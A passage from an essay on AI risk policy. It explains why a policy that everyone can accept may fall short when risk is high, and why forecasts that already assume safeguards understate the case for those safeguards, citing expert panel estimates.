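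| Long international pause | 3 | 0 | 50% | 6% |

With these figures, people who put the risk at 0.1% and at 10% could both vote for incident reporting, even though it removes only a hundredth of the risk. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Incident reporting would be, but a government that did nothing else would only reduce a true risk of 10% to 9.9%. Limiting policy to what everyone can accept could therefore be disastrous if the risk is high, though it is sensible if the risk is low.

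### Forecasts that already assume a response

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 1% if governments adopt strong safeguards and 20% if they don't. She thinks there is a 90% chance that they will, so her overall forecast is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

An official who reads "2.9%" might decide that the risk is too low to need safeguards and cancel them, which would raise the risk to 20%. The p in the threshold formula has to be the risk *without* the measure. Using 2.9% instead of 20% would make the safeguards seem worth about a seventh of their true value.

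A commenter on AI as Normal Technology illustrates the error with an asteroid. If astronomers found one heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it. Someone certain that the attempt would succeed could put the chance of impact near zero, but canceling the mission because of that forecast would be absurd.

People can also make the opposite mistake, treating a high conditional forecast as an overall prediction. The same forecaster's 20% is her estimate for a world without safeguards, and a newspaper that reported it as her overall prediction would exaggerate her view sevenfold. The Delphi study's finding of 18 risks above 10% is also conditional, because the experts assumed no new safeguards. Readers who expect new safeguards should therefore expect less danger than that finding suggests.

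The experts gave lower estimates when they assumed practical safeguards, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that all 24 risks stayed above 5%. The panel therefore thought safeguards would help without making any of the risks remote. The same people gave both sets of answers, and some may have lowered their second estimates because the question implied that safeguards work.

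It is hard to define a world without safeguards for AI. Climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI companies would try to make their systems controllable even if nobody feared extinction, because customers want products that follow instructions. When two forecasters are asked about the risk "without safeguards", one may therefore imagine that companies do no safety work, while the other imagines that they do only the safety work that helps sell their products.
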